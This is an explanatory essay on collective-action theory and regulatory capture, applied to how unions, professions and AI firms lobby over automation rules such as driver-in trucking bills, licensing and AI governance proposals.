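# How organised groups facing losses shape law on AI and automation

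## Why some groups organise and others do not

New technology often benefits many people slightly while its losses fall on a few. For example, FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* covers a projection that driverless freight could save American consumers $9 billion a year by 2035 if deployment moves fast. The consultancy Steer Group made the projection for the truck-automation company Aurora Innovation. The saving comes to about $70 a year for each of some 130 million households. It would reach them as slightly cheaper groceries and furniture, and their receipts wouldn't show that driverless trucks were the reason. *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%*, in the trade publication CCJ, reports that, in the same study, the cost of running a truck falls by 15% to 25% per mile, partly because carriers rely less on drivers.

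Drivers could lose their livelihoods to the same change. In Senate testimony for the Teamsters, a union that represents many American truckers, Scandaglia counted millions of jobs in or connected to commercial driving. The truckers' magazine Land Line also quoted Scandaglia as saying that driving is the most common occupation for American men without a college degree. Both sides had reason to choose large figures, since Aurora paid for its estimate and the union included jobs merely connected to driving. It is also unclear how many drivers would be laid off, because turnover is high and carriers might shrink by not replacing people who leave. Still, any reasonable correction would leave a gap between some tens of dollars a year and most of a year's income.

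The driver has a concentrated interest, which means that each member of a small group has a lot at stake. The shopper has a diffuse interest, which means that each person has little at stake, though the total may be huge. Whether drivers or shoppers shape the law depends a good deal on which group organises. Collective-action theory is the study of when people who share an interest act on it together.

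### Olson's argument

Until the 1960s, many political scientists more or less took it for granted that groups would organise. David Truman wrote in 1951 that groups arose almost spontaneously when economic or political change hurt people with something in common. The economist Mancur Olson thought this was a logical mistake. His argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) starts from the point that what groups win, such as a tariff, a higher union wage or a favourable law, is a collective good, meaning that if anyone in the group gets it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others.

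A driver-in bill, which would require a qualified human aboard a self-driving truck, would protect drivers whether or not they gave money to the campaign for it. In a large group, one person's money makes no noticeable difference to the result, so a driver who thinks only of personal gain keeps the money and waits for the others to win. Every driver can reason the same way, so the campaign may never start. Someone who benefits from what a group wins without paying towards it is called a free rider. Olson held that the problem remains even when every member agrees about the aim and the method.

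Olson argued that sensible members will not pay just because they foresee that the group's effort will collapse if nobody does. He compared them to firms in a competitive market. Every firm would gain if all of them held back output to keep the price up, but none does, because a firm acting alone would lose sales without moving the price. He also argued that loyalty and conviction are not enough, since even with the force of patriotism, no major state in modern history has lived on voluntary gifts instead of taxes. The comparison with states is weaker evidence about lobbies, because a state needs a large share of everyone's income, while a lobby can get by on modest gifts from a small fraction of its sympathisers.

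Small groups overcome the free-rider problem more often than large ones. In Olson's model, a member comes out ahead by paying for a collective good alone if its share of the group's gain, F, is greater than C/V, where C is the good's cost and V is its value to the whole group. In an industry of three equal firms, F is one third, so a campaign is worth funding alone if it returns more than three dollars to the industry for every dollar spent. With 5,000 equal workers, the campaign would have to return more than 5,000 dollars for every dollar spent. Even small groups tend to buy too little of the good, because each member stops spending once its own share of the next dollar's return drops below a dollar. When members differ in size, the largest pays a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

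### What one worker's fifty dollars buys

Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 households $10 each and saves 5,000 workers $1,000 each. The households lose $10 million and the workers gain $5 million, a net loss of $5 million. Suppose also that a $250,000 campaign, funded by $50 from each worker, raises the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The workers' expected gain from the campaign is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million, which is $200 for each worker's $50.

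If every contribution counts equally, one worker's $50 adds 20 ÷ 5,000 = 0.004 of a percentage point to the chance of passage, which is worth 4 cents to a worker with $1,000 at stake. The worker receives the other $199.96 of the expected gain whether or not they pay, provided the rest do. Olson's inequality leads to the same conclusion. The campaign costs a quarter of the group's expected gain (C/V = 1/4), so only a member who would receive more than a quarter of that gain would fund the campaign alone, and each worker would receive one five-thousandth.

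If each household gave 25 cents to a campaign against the rule, the households too would have $250,000. If that money cut the chance of passage by the same 20 points, each household would gain an expected $2, eight times what it gave. As a group, the households have the better investment. But one household's 25 cents would raise its own expected gain by only about two ten-thousandths of a cent, and a letter asking for the money would cost more than 25 cents.

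The lone worker's return per dollar is a hundred times the lone household's, but it is still less than a tenth of a cent. A large stake is therefore not enough to get a campaign paid for. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes an older illustration by Vilfredo Pareto, in which a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, who fights hard for it. This example obscures the difficulty because a single gainer has nobody to free-ride on, while five thousand gainers need some way of collecting from each other.

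### Dues, insurance and other devices

Olson had in mind a selective incentive, a benefit or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes to the group. It can be compulsory, as when an employer deducts union dues from every pay packet, so the worker never has to weigh $50 against 4 cents. It can also be a private reward. If the $50 comes with insurance or legal help worth $60 to the worker, paying makes sense even if the worker thinks the campaign is hopeless.

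Olson concluded that the big economic lobbies were by-products of organisations that people had joined for another reason. An organisation that only lobbied would have no way to compel membership and no private benefits to offer its members. American unions became stable only after they turned from politics to bargaining with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job. The Wagner Act of 1935, which helped unions to organise in this way, came before they had much political influence. Many states required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association. Doctors had strong private reasons to stay in their medical societies, which helped to defend them against malpractice suits. Olson cites one doctor who lost his membership after founding a cooperative hospital, and with it his insurance and the chance of having colleagues testify for him.

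An existing organisation has already paid for its staff, membership list and means of collecting money, so it pays only the additional cost of a lobbying campaign. Shoppers who would gain from cheaper freight have no such organisation, and building one would cost more than most of them would save.

If people join a group for its insurance or because a contract requires it, its size is poor evidence that members support its lobbying, and Olson noted that leaders can use the organisation for ends that its members do not share. American law has also weakened unions' power to compel payment since Olson wrote. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Communications Workers v. Beck* lets private-sector workers who are not full union members refuse to pay for lobbying, and about half the states now forbid contracts that require workers to pay union fees.

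### Group size and outside money

Olson's boldest claim was that larger groups do less to further their common interests. This conflates how much each member gives with how much the group gives in total. Esteban and Ray accept that each member of a larger group gives less, but ask when the group's total still rises, using a model in which rival groups increase their odds of winning through effort.

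Whether a group organises depends on whether its members must divide what they win and on how steeply the cost of effort rises. A law requiring a driver in the vehicle protects one driver without taking anything from another, while each new claimant on a fixed compensation fund leaves less for the others. The formula α = *a·v″(a)/v′(a)* measures how steeply the cost of effort rises, where *a* is a member's effort and *v(a)* is its cost. α is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort goes up by 1%. It is 0 when each unit of effort costs the same as the last, and 1 when total cost grows with the square of effort.

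A large group is at its greatest disadvantage when the prize is a fixed pot divided among its members. Doubling the membership then halves each member's stake. If α and the rest of the contest stay the same, each member's effort shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/α). At α = 1, each member gives half as much and the total is unchanged. At α = 2, each gives about 29% less and the total rises by 41%. At α = 0.5, each gives a quarter as much and the total halves. Any part of the prize that members can enjoy without dividing it helps the larger group. The larger group therefore does at least as well when α is 1 or more, however divisible the prize, and when α is below 1, Olson's claim still fails if enough of the prize can be enjoyed undivided.

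The result favours groups that give time. A day has only 24 hours, so each extra hour is harder to give than the last, and people without much money cannot easily borrow to lobby. Esteban and Ray therefore expect broad groups to fight over job training or welfare, and narrow groups to use money to fight over tariffs and tax cuts. Truck drivers who can fill a hearing room are closer to the broad groups. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the first bit of effort is no burden, so everybody gives something. A household that has never heard of a bill must first find out about it, and that alone may be more trouble than the $10 at stake is worth.

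A group's size alone is a poor guide to whether it will act. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, by the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), argues that the effect of size depends on jointness of supply, meaning whether a good can serve more people without costing more. The empirical tests are also mixed. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups supplied a shared good as well as small ones did, even though each contribution was almost negligible. But laboratory subjects already know that the good exists and have been asked to contribute, and outside the laboratory an organiser has to do much of that work. *Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas whose residents jointly guard their forests, and finds that medium-sized villages did much better than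 small or large ones.

The political scientist Jack Walker counted groups that are hard to explain with Olson's theory. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), he surveyed national membership associations in 1980 and 1981 and got usable answers from 564. Citizen groups, which anyone may join whatever their job, appeared to have multiplied since 1960. Few of them relied on selective incentives, and only about 15% offered insurance. They had patrons instead, and 89% had started with outside money, compared with 34% of groups drawn from profit-making trades. Gifts and grants from non-members supplied 43% of the citizen groups' revenue and 3% of the trade groups'. Trade groups had a less visible form of patronage, since a few big firms often paid most of the dues. In 1981 members of the US Chamber of Commerce paid anything from $100 to more than $75,000, as Olson's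 remark about the great and the small would suggest.

Walker left out unions and corporations, which Olson's account fits best, and could survey only groups that still existed in 1980, so we can't tell from the figures how many groups found a patron and folded anyway. Even so, the figures limit how far Olson's account applies. People with a diffuse interest can be represented if a rich patron cares about it, but the patron's wishes then matter as well as the members'. The United Auto Workers paid for much of the work of Students for a Democratic Society in the 1960s, and when the union withdrew its grants, the student group's staff and central organisation collapsed almost at once.

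### Four kinds of politics

Another political scientist, James Q. Wilson, asked how the distribution of costs and benefits affects the kind of politics that follows. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a volume Wilson edited, sets out the four types. The automation examples here are illustrations.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | *Interest-group politics.* A driver-in bill: drivers gain, and companies that build self-driving trucks lose. | *Client politics.* A rule that only a licensed professional may do a task that software could do: the profession gains, and its customers each pay a little more. |
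| **Benefits spread over many** | *Entrepreneurial politics.* A duty on makers of self-driving vehicles to report every crash: the makers pay, and all road users gain. | *Majoritarian politics.* Insurance against job loss from automation, paid for by a small tax on all wages: nearly everyone pays, and nearly everyone might claim. |

Client politics tends to be quiet because the losers hardly notice. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, entrepreneurial politics is named after the politician or campaigner who finds it worthwhile to organise people who have not organised themselves.

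The worked example above is pure client politics, with 5,000 gainers and a million inattentive losers. An actual driver-in bill would look the same if only drivers and shoppers were counted. Counting the truck-automation firms as well moves it to another cell, so the classification depends on who is counted. The legal scholar Peter Schuck raised a harder objection, which DeLong repeats, that often nobody knows beforehand how costs and benefits will fall. This is usually the case with a new technology. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that politics itself decides who gains and who pays, and so sorts issues by whether each side is organised. This is more practical, but whether a side is organised is what Olson was trying to explain.

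Wilson did not think the scheme explained much by itself. His book was partly a reaction against theories of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favour a regulated or organised group over the public. George Stigler had recently given capture theory an economic form. Wilson thought a single theory of regulatory politics "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease", and gave weight to the ideas that officials bring to the job. An unorganised public can also win when salience is high, meaning that politicians expect ordinary voters to notice.

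### What a group can ask for

An organised group still has to choose what kind of rule to seek. A statute binds everyone in its territory, but it needs a legislative majority and usually the signature of a governor or president. Federal law can also preempt, or override, a state statute. In Maryland, Teamsters locals testified for HB 1447, a "driver-in" bill that would require a human operator in large commercial autonomous vehicles. *Embracing the future*, a Washington Examiner opinion article hostile to such bills, describes the Maryland effort as part of a nationwide campaign to protect existing jobs.

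Agency officials make rules under powers that a statute has already given them. Fewer people decide on a rule than on a statute, and the losing side can challenge it in court. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued regulations that let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless heavy-duty trucks, and the Teamsters sued over them in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

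A union and a group of employers can sign a collective contract without going through a legislature. The contract binds only them and expires on a fixed date. Hollywood's writers and actors got terms on AI this way. The union's leverage is the strike, and unions already have the organisation that Olson described, including dues and membership lists, to bargain like this.

Licensing rules determine who may do a kind of work. The state boards that usually apply them are often made up largely of members of the profession, so the people who interpret a rule may belong to the group that wants it. A board can sometimes stretch an old definition of professional practice to cover software without a new law.

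There are three rival views of how organised groups shape law on AI and automation. The first is that they protect their own income by securing rules that give them a rent, meaning income above what they would earn in open competition, at the public's expense. The second is that organised workers protect the public, because they see a technology's dangers early and have the organisation that a dispersed public lacks. The third is that the AI industry is the strongest lobby, since its leading companies are few and rich enough to fund a campaign without dues or payroll deductions, so workers win few lasting gains. These views differ on who is best organised and whether a group's interest coincides with the public's, and they predict different outcomes. If groups mainly guard income, their rules should shield incumbents even where the evidence of danger is weak. If workers protect the public,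 people outside the group should be measurably safer or better off. If the industry dominates, restrictive rules should fail or be preempted wherever the companies jointly oppose them.

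## The case that organised groups protect their own income

On this view, a rule that limits automation is mostly a way for an organised group to keep income it would otherwise lose. The view comes from public choice, a branch of economics that assumes voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests in politics much as buyers and sellers do in a market. People who hold it don't have to think anyone is lying. A legislator may sincerely believe the safety case for a bill, but has heard only that case, and not the case for cheaper goods, because only one side could afford to send somebody to argue for it.

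### Regulation as something a group buys

The central claim of *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. For much of the twentieth century, most economists had instead seen regulation as a way to correct market failures for the public good. Stigler treated it as a product with buyers and sellers. Only the state can lawfully force people to pay money or stop an activity. An industry or occupation that wants to use this power goes to a political party and offers what Stigler called "votes and resources" in return. The resources may be campaign money, fund-raising work or jobs for party workers.

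A majority could reject such rules if it voted on them one at a time, but voters choose between candidates who each hold positions on hundreds of issues. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries faces ten determined opponents at the next election, and wins few votes from the shoppers who saved a little on each industry's products.

Stigler listed four things a group may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, restraints on substitutes for what it sells, and control of prices. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. A machine that does a worker's job is a substitute in the same sense, so limits on automation fit the theory.

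Groups often prefer restrictions on competition to cash subsidies, even when cash would cost the public less. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. The refiners didn't press for cash because every new refinery would have claimed a share of it. Stigler therefore expected any occupation with enough political power to try to control who may enter it.

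### Stigler's tests on trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads, mainly over short distances. If the railroads influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones, because trucks hurt the railroads most there. States where many farmers owned trucks should have had looser limits, since farmers were a powerful lobby. Stigler also expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks, because the public would worry less about damage to them.

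For four-wheel trucks, all three expectations held across the 48 states. An average rail haul 100 miles longer was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. An extra 100 trucks per 1,000 farm workers was associated with a limit about 3,400 pounds higher, and an extra 10 percentage points of high-quality highway with one about 2,600 pounds higher. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from zero. The evidence from Texas and Louisiana is more direct. Both let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

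Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that even without the railroads' influence, officials who cared only about safety might have set similar limits. Thinly populated states might have longer rail hauls anyway, and heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there. Stigler's calculation allows for the quality of the roads but not for how many people lived near them. The objection doesn't explain the rule in Texas and Louisiana, since stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck more dangerous.

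The licensing test gave weaker results. Stigler recorded the year in which each state first regulated entry to each of 11 occupations. He expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had more members, and so more votes, and if more of them lived in big cities, where they would be easier to organise. Of the 22 effects he estimated, 13 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For embalmers, the two factors explained less than 1% of the variation between states. When he pooled the occupations, size made no clear difference, but a state where half of an occupation's members lived in large cities licensed it about six years earlier than a state where none did. Stigler called the results "not robust" and partly blamed the data. He had used the number of barbers in 1930, for example, although 14 states were already licensing barbers by 1910.

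Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions as they were in 1960. People in ten licensed professions earned $8,741 a year on average, against $5,768 in seven unlicensed ones. About 40% of people in the licensed professions worked for an employer, compared with 88.5% in the unlicensed ones. This fits the theory, because a newspaper that would have to pay more for licensed reporters has a reason to fight the licence, while a dentist's patients each have too little at stake. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the licensing test with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with many livestock licensed them later. But the gap in pay proves little, because a licence can raise pay, a well-paid profession can more easily win a licence, and people want more assurance about a surgeon than about a musician.

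### Why no group wins everything

In Stigler's account, groups bid for the state's help and the highest bidder wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed why even the winner gets less than it wants. The politician in Peltzman's model decides how much to transfer from one group to another, and aims for the largest possible majority:

M = *n·f* − (*N* − *n*)·*h*

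In this model, a politician transfers money from losers to gainers. Each extra dollar that a gainer receives raises their net chance of supporting the politician by less than the one before, while each extra dollar that a loser pays raises their net chance of opposing the politician by more. The politician stops when the next dollar would lose as many votes as it won, which happens before the group has taken everything it could.

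Suppose a delivery costs $20 to make and customers buy 100 deliveries minus one for every dollar of the price. Producers make the most profit, $1,600, at a price of $60. Cutting the price to $55 costs the producers only $25 and gains the customers $212.50, so a politician who wants even a few customers' votes will make the cut. At a price of $20, the producers make no profit. Raising it to $25 earns them $375 and costs the customers $387.50, so a politician who wants some support from the producers will make that change too. The price therefore settles between $20 and $60.

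The economist Gary Becker's 1983 model of competition between pressure groups deals with the waste in such transfers, meaning the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains. Raising the price from $20 to $25 wastes $12.50, or about 3 cents for each dollar the producers gain, while raising it from $55 to $60 wastes $187.50, or $7.50 for each dollar. As the waste grows, the gainers push less hard for the favour and those who pay for it push back harder. Becker used this to explain why governments correct some market failures as well as favouring the powerful. A rule that removes waste leaves more to share, so it meets less resistance.

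If Becker is right, limits on automation probably become harder to defend as machines improve. A rule that requires a person to work beside a machine wastes little money while the machine still needs help, but once the machine can work alone, most of that person's wage is wasted and the firms paying it have more reason to oppose the rule.

From the 1930s, a federal agency called the Interstate Commerce Commission limited competition in trucking, which kept rates high and benefited trucking firms and their unionised workers. In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman worked on a White House plan to allow more competition. He recalls in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) that the Republican leader in the House told officials to drop the plan, because most representatives had some truckers and a local branch of the Teamsters union in their districts. The officials gave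 in. The truckers and Teamsters had been lobbying hard, while the railroads and the firms that shipped goods, which stood to gain from the plan, had not.

The Republican leader was Gerald Ford. By 1975 he was president and had made deregulation a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 agenda. The lobby that had frightened Congress largely fell apart. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices valuable to politicians, and to the billions Congress was spending to rescue bankrupt railroads. This explanation fits a little awkwardly with his own model, in which regulation favours producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions, since producers lost during the hard times of the 1970s.

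### Why losers lobby harder

Shrinking industries get a large share of government favours. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) point out in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* that the most protected industries in the United States and Europe, including farming, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, had been declining for decades. This is surprising because growing industries have more money to lobby with, and politicians should value money from either kind of industry equally.

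Their explanation is that firms in a shrinking industry can keep what they win by lobbying, while firms in a growing industry lose most of it to new competitors. Suppose that starting a business costs $100, which the owner can never recover, and that $100 invested elsewhere would earn $10 a year. Firms in a growing industry already earn about $10. If they win a rule worth $3 a year to each of them, the higher return attracts new firms until every firm earns about $10 again, and the firms that paid for the lobbying gain almost nothing. Firms in a shrinking industry may earn only $6, but they stay because they can't get their $100 back. The same rule raises their earnings to $9, which is still too little to attract new firms, so they keep the full $3.

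Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud suggest that the same reasoning covers workers whose skills are useful only in a declining trade. Few young people will spend years learning a trade that pays badly and may disappear, so existing workers can keep the benefits of any protection they win. A union that controls newcomers' pay could also gain from lobbying in a growing trade. The reasoning fits truck driving less well because a new driver can train in weeks. If a rule raised drivers' pay, new drivers would soon enter the trade and share the gain.

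There is plenty of evidence that declining industries get more protection, but less evidence that their lobbying is the reason. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud report early results from American data in which falling demand was associated with more lobbying only in industries with large unrecoverable investments, and only in some versions of the analysis. Decline alone also does not guarantee help. The real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, but the government mostly helped those in well-organised industries, such as clothing.

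Loss aversion is another explanation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, often about twice as strongly. A worker may therefore fight harder to keep $1,000 than somebody else would to win it. Voters and politicians may feel the same way on the worker's behalf. The economist Anne Krueger argued that people care more about known individuals than about unknown ones. Workers whose jobs a machine threatens can testify at a hearing, while nobody yet knows who will hold the jobs that the machine creates.

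Uncertainty can produce the same result without any such feelings. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe an example by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Out of 100 workers, 45 are in an industry that a reform would help, and 55 are in one that it would hurt. The reform would move 15 of the 55 into the industry that gains, so 60 workers would end up better off. But nobody knows in advance which 15 will move. Each of the 55 has only a 27% chance of moving, so all of them may oppose the reform.

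### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI rules

Politicians can refuse a group that asks for money more easily than one that asks for safety. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the name "bootleggers and Baptists" to alliances between people with money at stake and people with a moral case. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain because the legal shops are shut. Even if the two groups never meet, the Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers have a lasting financial interest in keeping the law.

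A union's members may stand to lose their jobs and also know a good deal about the dangers, but opponents of driver-in bills tend to see only the financial motive. The Washington Examiner article compares the bills to "featherbedding", an old railroad term for rules that require more workers than the job needs.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's idea to AI. It treats AI safety advocates as the Baptists and leading AI firms as the likely bootleggers, because the cost of complying with rules falls hardest on smaller rivals. R Street accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that nobody has to plan the alliance, but argues that the result is the same as if the firms had lobbied for the rules themselves. It adds that competition gives the leading firms a motive, since the price of generative AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. The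 fall in price shows why a firm might want protection, but not that any firm has obtained it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned with opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing something else. Regulation costs money to administer and reduces output now, and over time it also prevents products that somebody would otherwise have developed. The people who would have benefited from those products are the most extreme case of a diffuse interest, because a patient whom an uninvented tool would have cured doesn't know there is anything to lobby for. Cato objects to Colorado's 2024 law, which requires developers and users of certain AI systems to look for harms in advance. It is also wary of "robot taxes" on firms that replace workers with machines, and it recommends experimenting with professional licensing. It prefers Utah's approach, which clarifies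 how existing law applies to AI and lets firms seek temporary relief from some rules while they test a product. But the benefits of a rule can be just as hard to see as its costs, because a person whom the rule protected from a faulty tool doesn't know it either.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball accepts that the firms building the most capable AI models pose unusual risks. But he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he also objects to one on political grounds. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball hopes that competition between the private bodies would reveal which approaches to oversight work best.

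These proposals are open to the same suspicions as ordinary regulation. A few rich firms have good reason to lobby for protection from lawsuits, and a certifier that competes for developers' business has a reason to be lenient. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as an example of private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the firms selling the securities paid for the ratings. Ball foresees a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but they depend on the government to supervise the certifiers, and a lobby could try to influence the supervisor.

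### Where the argument is weak

A rule can benefit the public even if its backers support it for selfish reasons. Lancieri and Zingales mention that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. If those controls prevented more harm than they cost, the public gained, whatever the company's motive. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. A group's motive is still a reason to check its evidence and to ask whether a cheaper rule would achieve the same result.

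Many industries also fought the rules they supposedly obtained for their own benefit. Peltzman now thinks firms often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, although they usually gain influence over an agency once it exists. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he writes that Stigler's theory fits trucking and occupational licences but does not easily explain the environmental and other social regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote. Carpenter, in ProMarket (2021), writes that established drug companies fought the federal drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though they stood to benefit most from them.

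Stigler thought researchers should work out a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter's main objection is that knowing who gained from a rule doesn't tell us who designed it. In 2004 he showed that a neutral regulator could end up favouring large, old firms just because it has more data about them. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutierrez and Philippon studied American industries over 40 years and found that regulation held back the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. This is good evidence that rules can shelter big firms, but weaker evidence that the big firms wrote them.

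A researcher who infers a law's purpose from its result can explain any result. A group's win can be attributed to good organisation, and its loss to opponents with more at stake or to waste that had grown too large. Versions of the same theory explain both why trucking regulation lasted for more than forty years and why it then collapsed. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' theory the most promising account of capture but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. Forty years later, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, still saw substantial difficulties in showing that capture had occurred, or how far it had gone. A fair test therefore needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

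### Three predictions

Groups that are mainly protecting their income would care more about rules on who does the work than about how well it gets done. They would want a human in place however well a machine performed in tests, whereas a group concerned mainly with safety could accept a standard that a machine might one day meet. This prediction is wrong if groups regularly agree to limits that end once a machine passes a published test.

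If this explanation is right, restrictions should also depend more on how organised the threatened workers are than on how dangerous the AI is. Of two uses of AI with similar risks, the one that threatens an organised occupation should face the stricter rule. Professions that sell to the general public should do better in legislatures than people who work for a few large firms, since those firms can organise against them. If the strictest rules appear where errors and injuries are most common, regardless of who has a lobby, the public-interest explanation is better.

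Finally, if Peltzman and Becker are right, groups should get less protection than they ask for, and that protection should weaken as machines improve. Groups should lose protection when the cost of a limit becomes large or easy to see, as the truckers did in the 1970s. A limit that lasted for decades despite an obvious cost and well-organised opponents would be evidence against Peltzman and Becker.

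## The case that organised workers protect the public

Stigler expected the few organised groups to use the law at everyone else's expense. Other scholars start from the same imbalance but argue that organised groups can also protect the public. Shoppers, patients and job applicants may share a worry about AI but lack the organisation to lobby about it. If a union has the same worry, its lobbying may be the only way their concern reaches a legislature.

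A nurses' union that already employs a lobbyist, for example, can lobby on a bill about AI in hospitals for little extra money. Patients can benefit even if the nurses act only in their own interest, as long as both groups object to the same thing.

### Countervailing power and collective voice

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a broader version of this argument in *American Capitalism* (1952). Most economists relied on competition between sellers to keep prices down, but Galbraith pointed out that a few firms dominated industries such as steel and cars. He thought strong organisations on the other side of the market often restrained such firms, and called this countervailing power. A manufacturer might have to lower its prices for a large retail chain, for example, or raise wages under pressure from a union.

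Large profits gave workers a reason to organise, because they could claim a share. Strong unions therefore formed in steel and cars, but hardly at all among the hired hands of small farmers. Galbraith thought scattered people often needed the government's help to organise, and saw the Wagner Act as an example.

Galbraith admitted that the system worked badly when demand was strong, because an employer could then grant a raise and pass the cost on to customers. Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful organisations may divide a monopoly's profit between them, with no obligation to leave any for the public. A union can therefore check an employer's power without helping the employer's customers.

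Richard Freeman and James Medoff, in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), described unions as having two faces. One is the monopoly that Stigler had in mind, which wins its members a rent, and the other is collective voice. A worker who dislikes the dust in a workshop can quit or complain, but few people complain alone. Everyone benefits from cleaner air, so each worker is tempted to leave the complaining to others, and anyone who does speak up may lose their job. A union can complain on everyone's behalf with less risk that anyone is sacked. Workers face the same problem when scheduling software treats them badly, and a lone worker may not even be able to find out how the software decides.

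Freeman and Medoff found that union members quit less often than similar non-union workers on the same pay. They put the economic loss from unions' monopoly power over wages at well under 1% of national output. Their claim that unions often raise productivity has held up less well, and later researchers found that the effect varies by industry and country.

They also found that unions had done better in Congress with laws for workers or poor people in general than with laws to strengthen unions. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, backed Medicare, the public health insurance for older people that Congress passed in 1965. The American Medical Association, the doctors' organisation, opposed it. In 1978, however, a Senate filibuster stopped a labour-law reform that unions badly wanted. This record suggests that unions have been useful allies to people outside them, though it is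 better evidence of what legislators will grant than of what unions want most.

### Who gains from a new machine

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has raised living standards widely only when workers had the power to claim a share of the gains. They reject the common belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages.

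Suppose 100 workers make 10,000 parts a day, and the owner buys machines that let 50 workers make the same number. Output per worker doubles, from 100 parts a day to 200. But if the machines do nearly everything, a 51st worker would add almost no output, so the owner has no reason to compete for workers by paying more. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rise broadly when a technology makes additional workers more useful, for instance by creating new tasks, and when workers have enough bargaining power to share in the profits.

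Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case is Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, by his estimates, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the change partly to technologies that needed more workers, such as railways, and partly to political reform, including wider voting rights and legal unions. They make a similar argument about the United States after the Second World War, when strong unions bargained over new machinery as well as pay.

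Allen explained the British figures differently. He argued that early industry needed a great deal of capital, which raised profits at the expense of wages, and that wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. The timing also weakens the case for crediting unions in particular, because only about a tenth of British workers belonged to one in the early 1890s, when wages had already been rising for decades. Acemoglu and Johnson's idea of power is broader than union membership, which makes their claim more plausible but harder to test. Even if they are right about whole economies, one union's veto over one machine could still leave the public worse off.

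### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the fullest statement of American labour's programme. It sets out four pages of principles for the federation's Workers First Initiative on AI. At the launch, the AFL-CIO said it had 63 member unions and nearly 15 million workers.

The federation wants a human to review automated decisions and workers to have a right of appeal over scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect and get their consent. They would also negotiate before bringing in new technology and give notice of job cuts, with income support and retraining for people who lose their jobs. Developers would need permission to train AI on creative work and would have to pay for it. Its principles also cover testing before and during use, protection for whistleblowers, legal liability for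 harm, and a worker's right to override an AI system, especially where lives are at stake.

The AFL-CIO argues that people who work with a system every day notice its faults before executives or engineers do. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-friendly think tank, makes the same point in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief it produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and other groups. The brief uses Galbraith's term and asks Congress for laws such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions.

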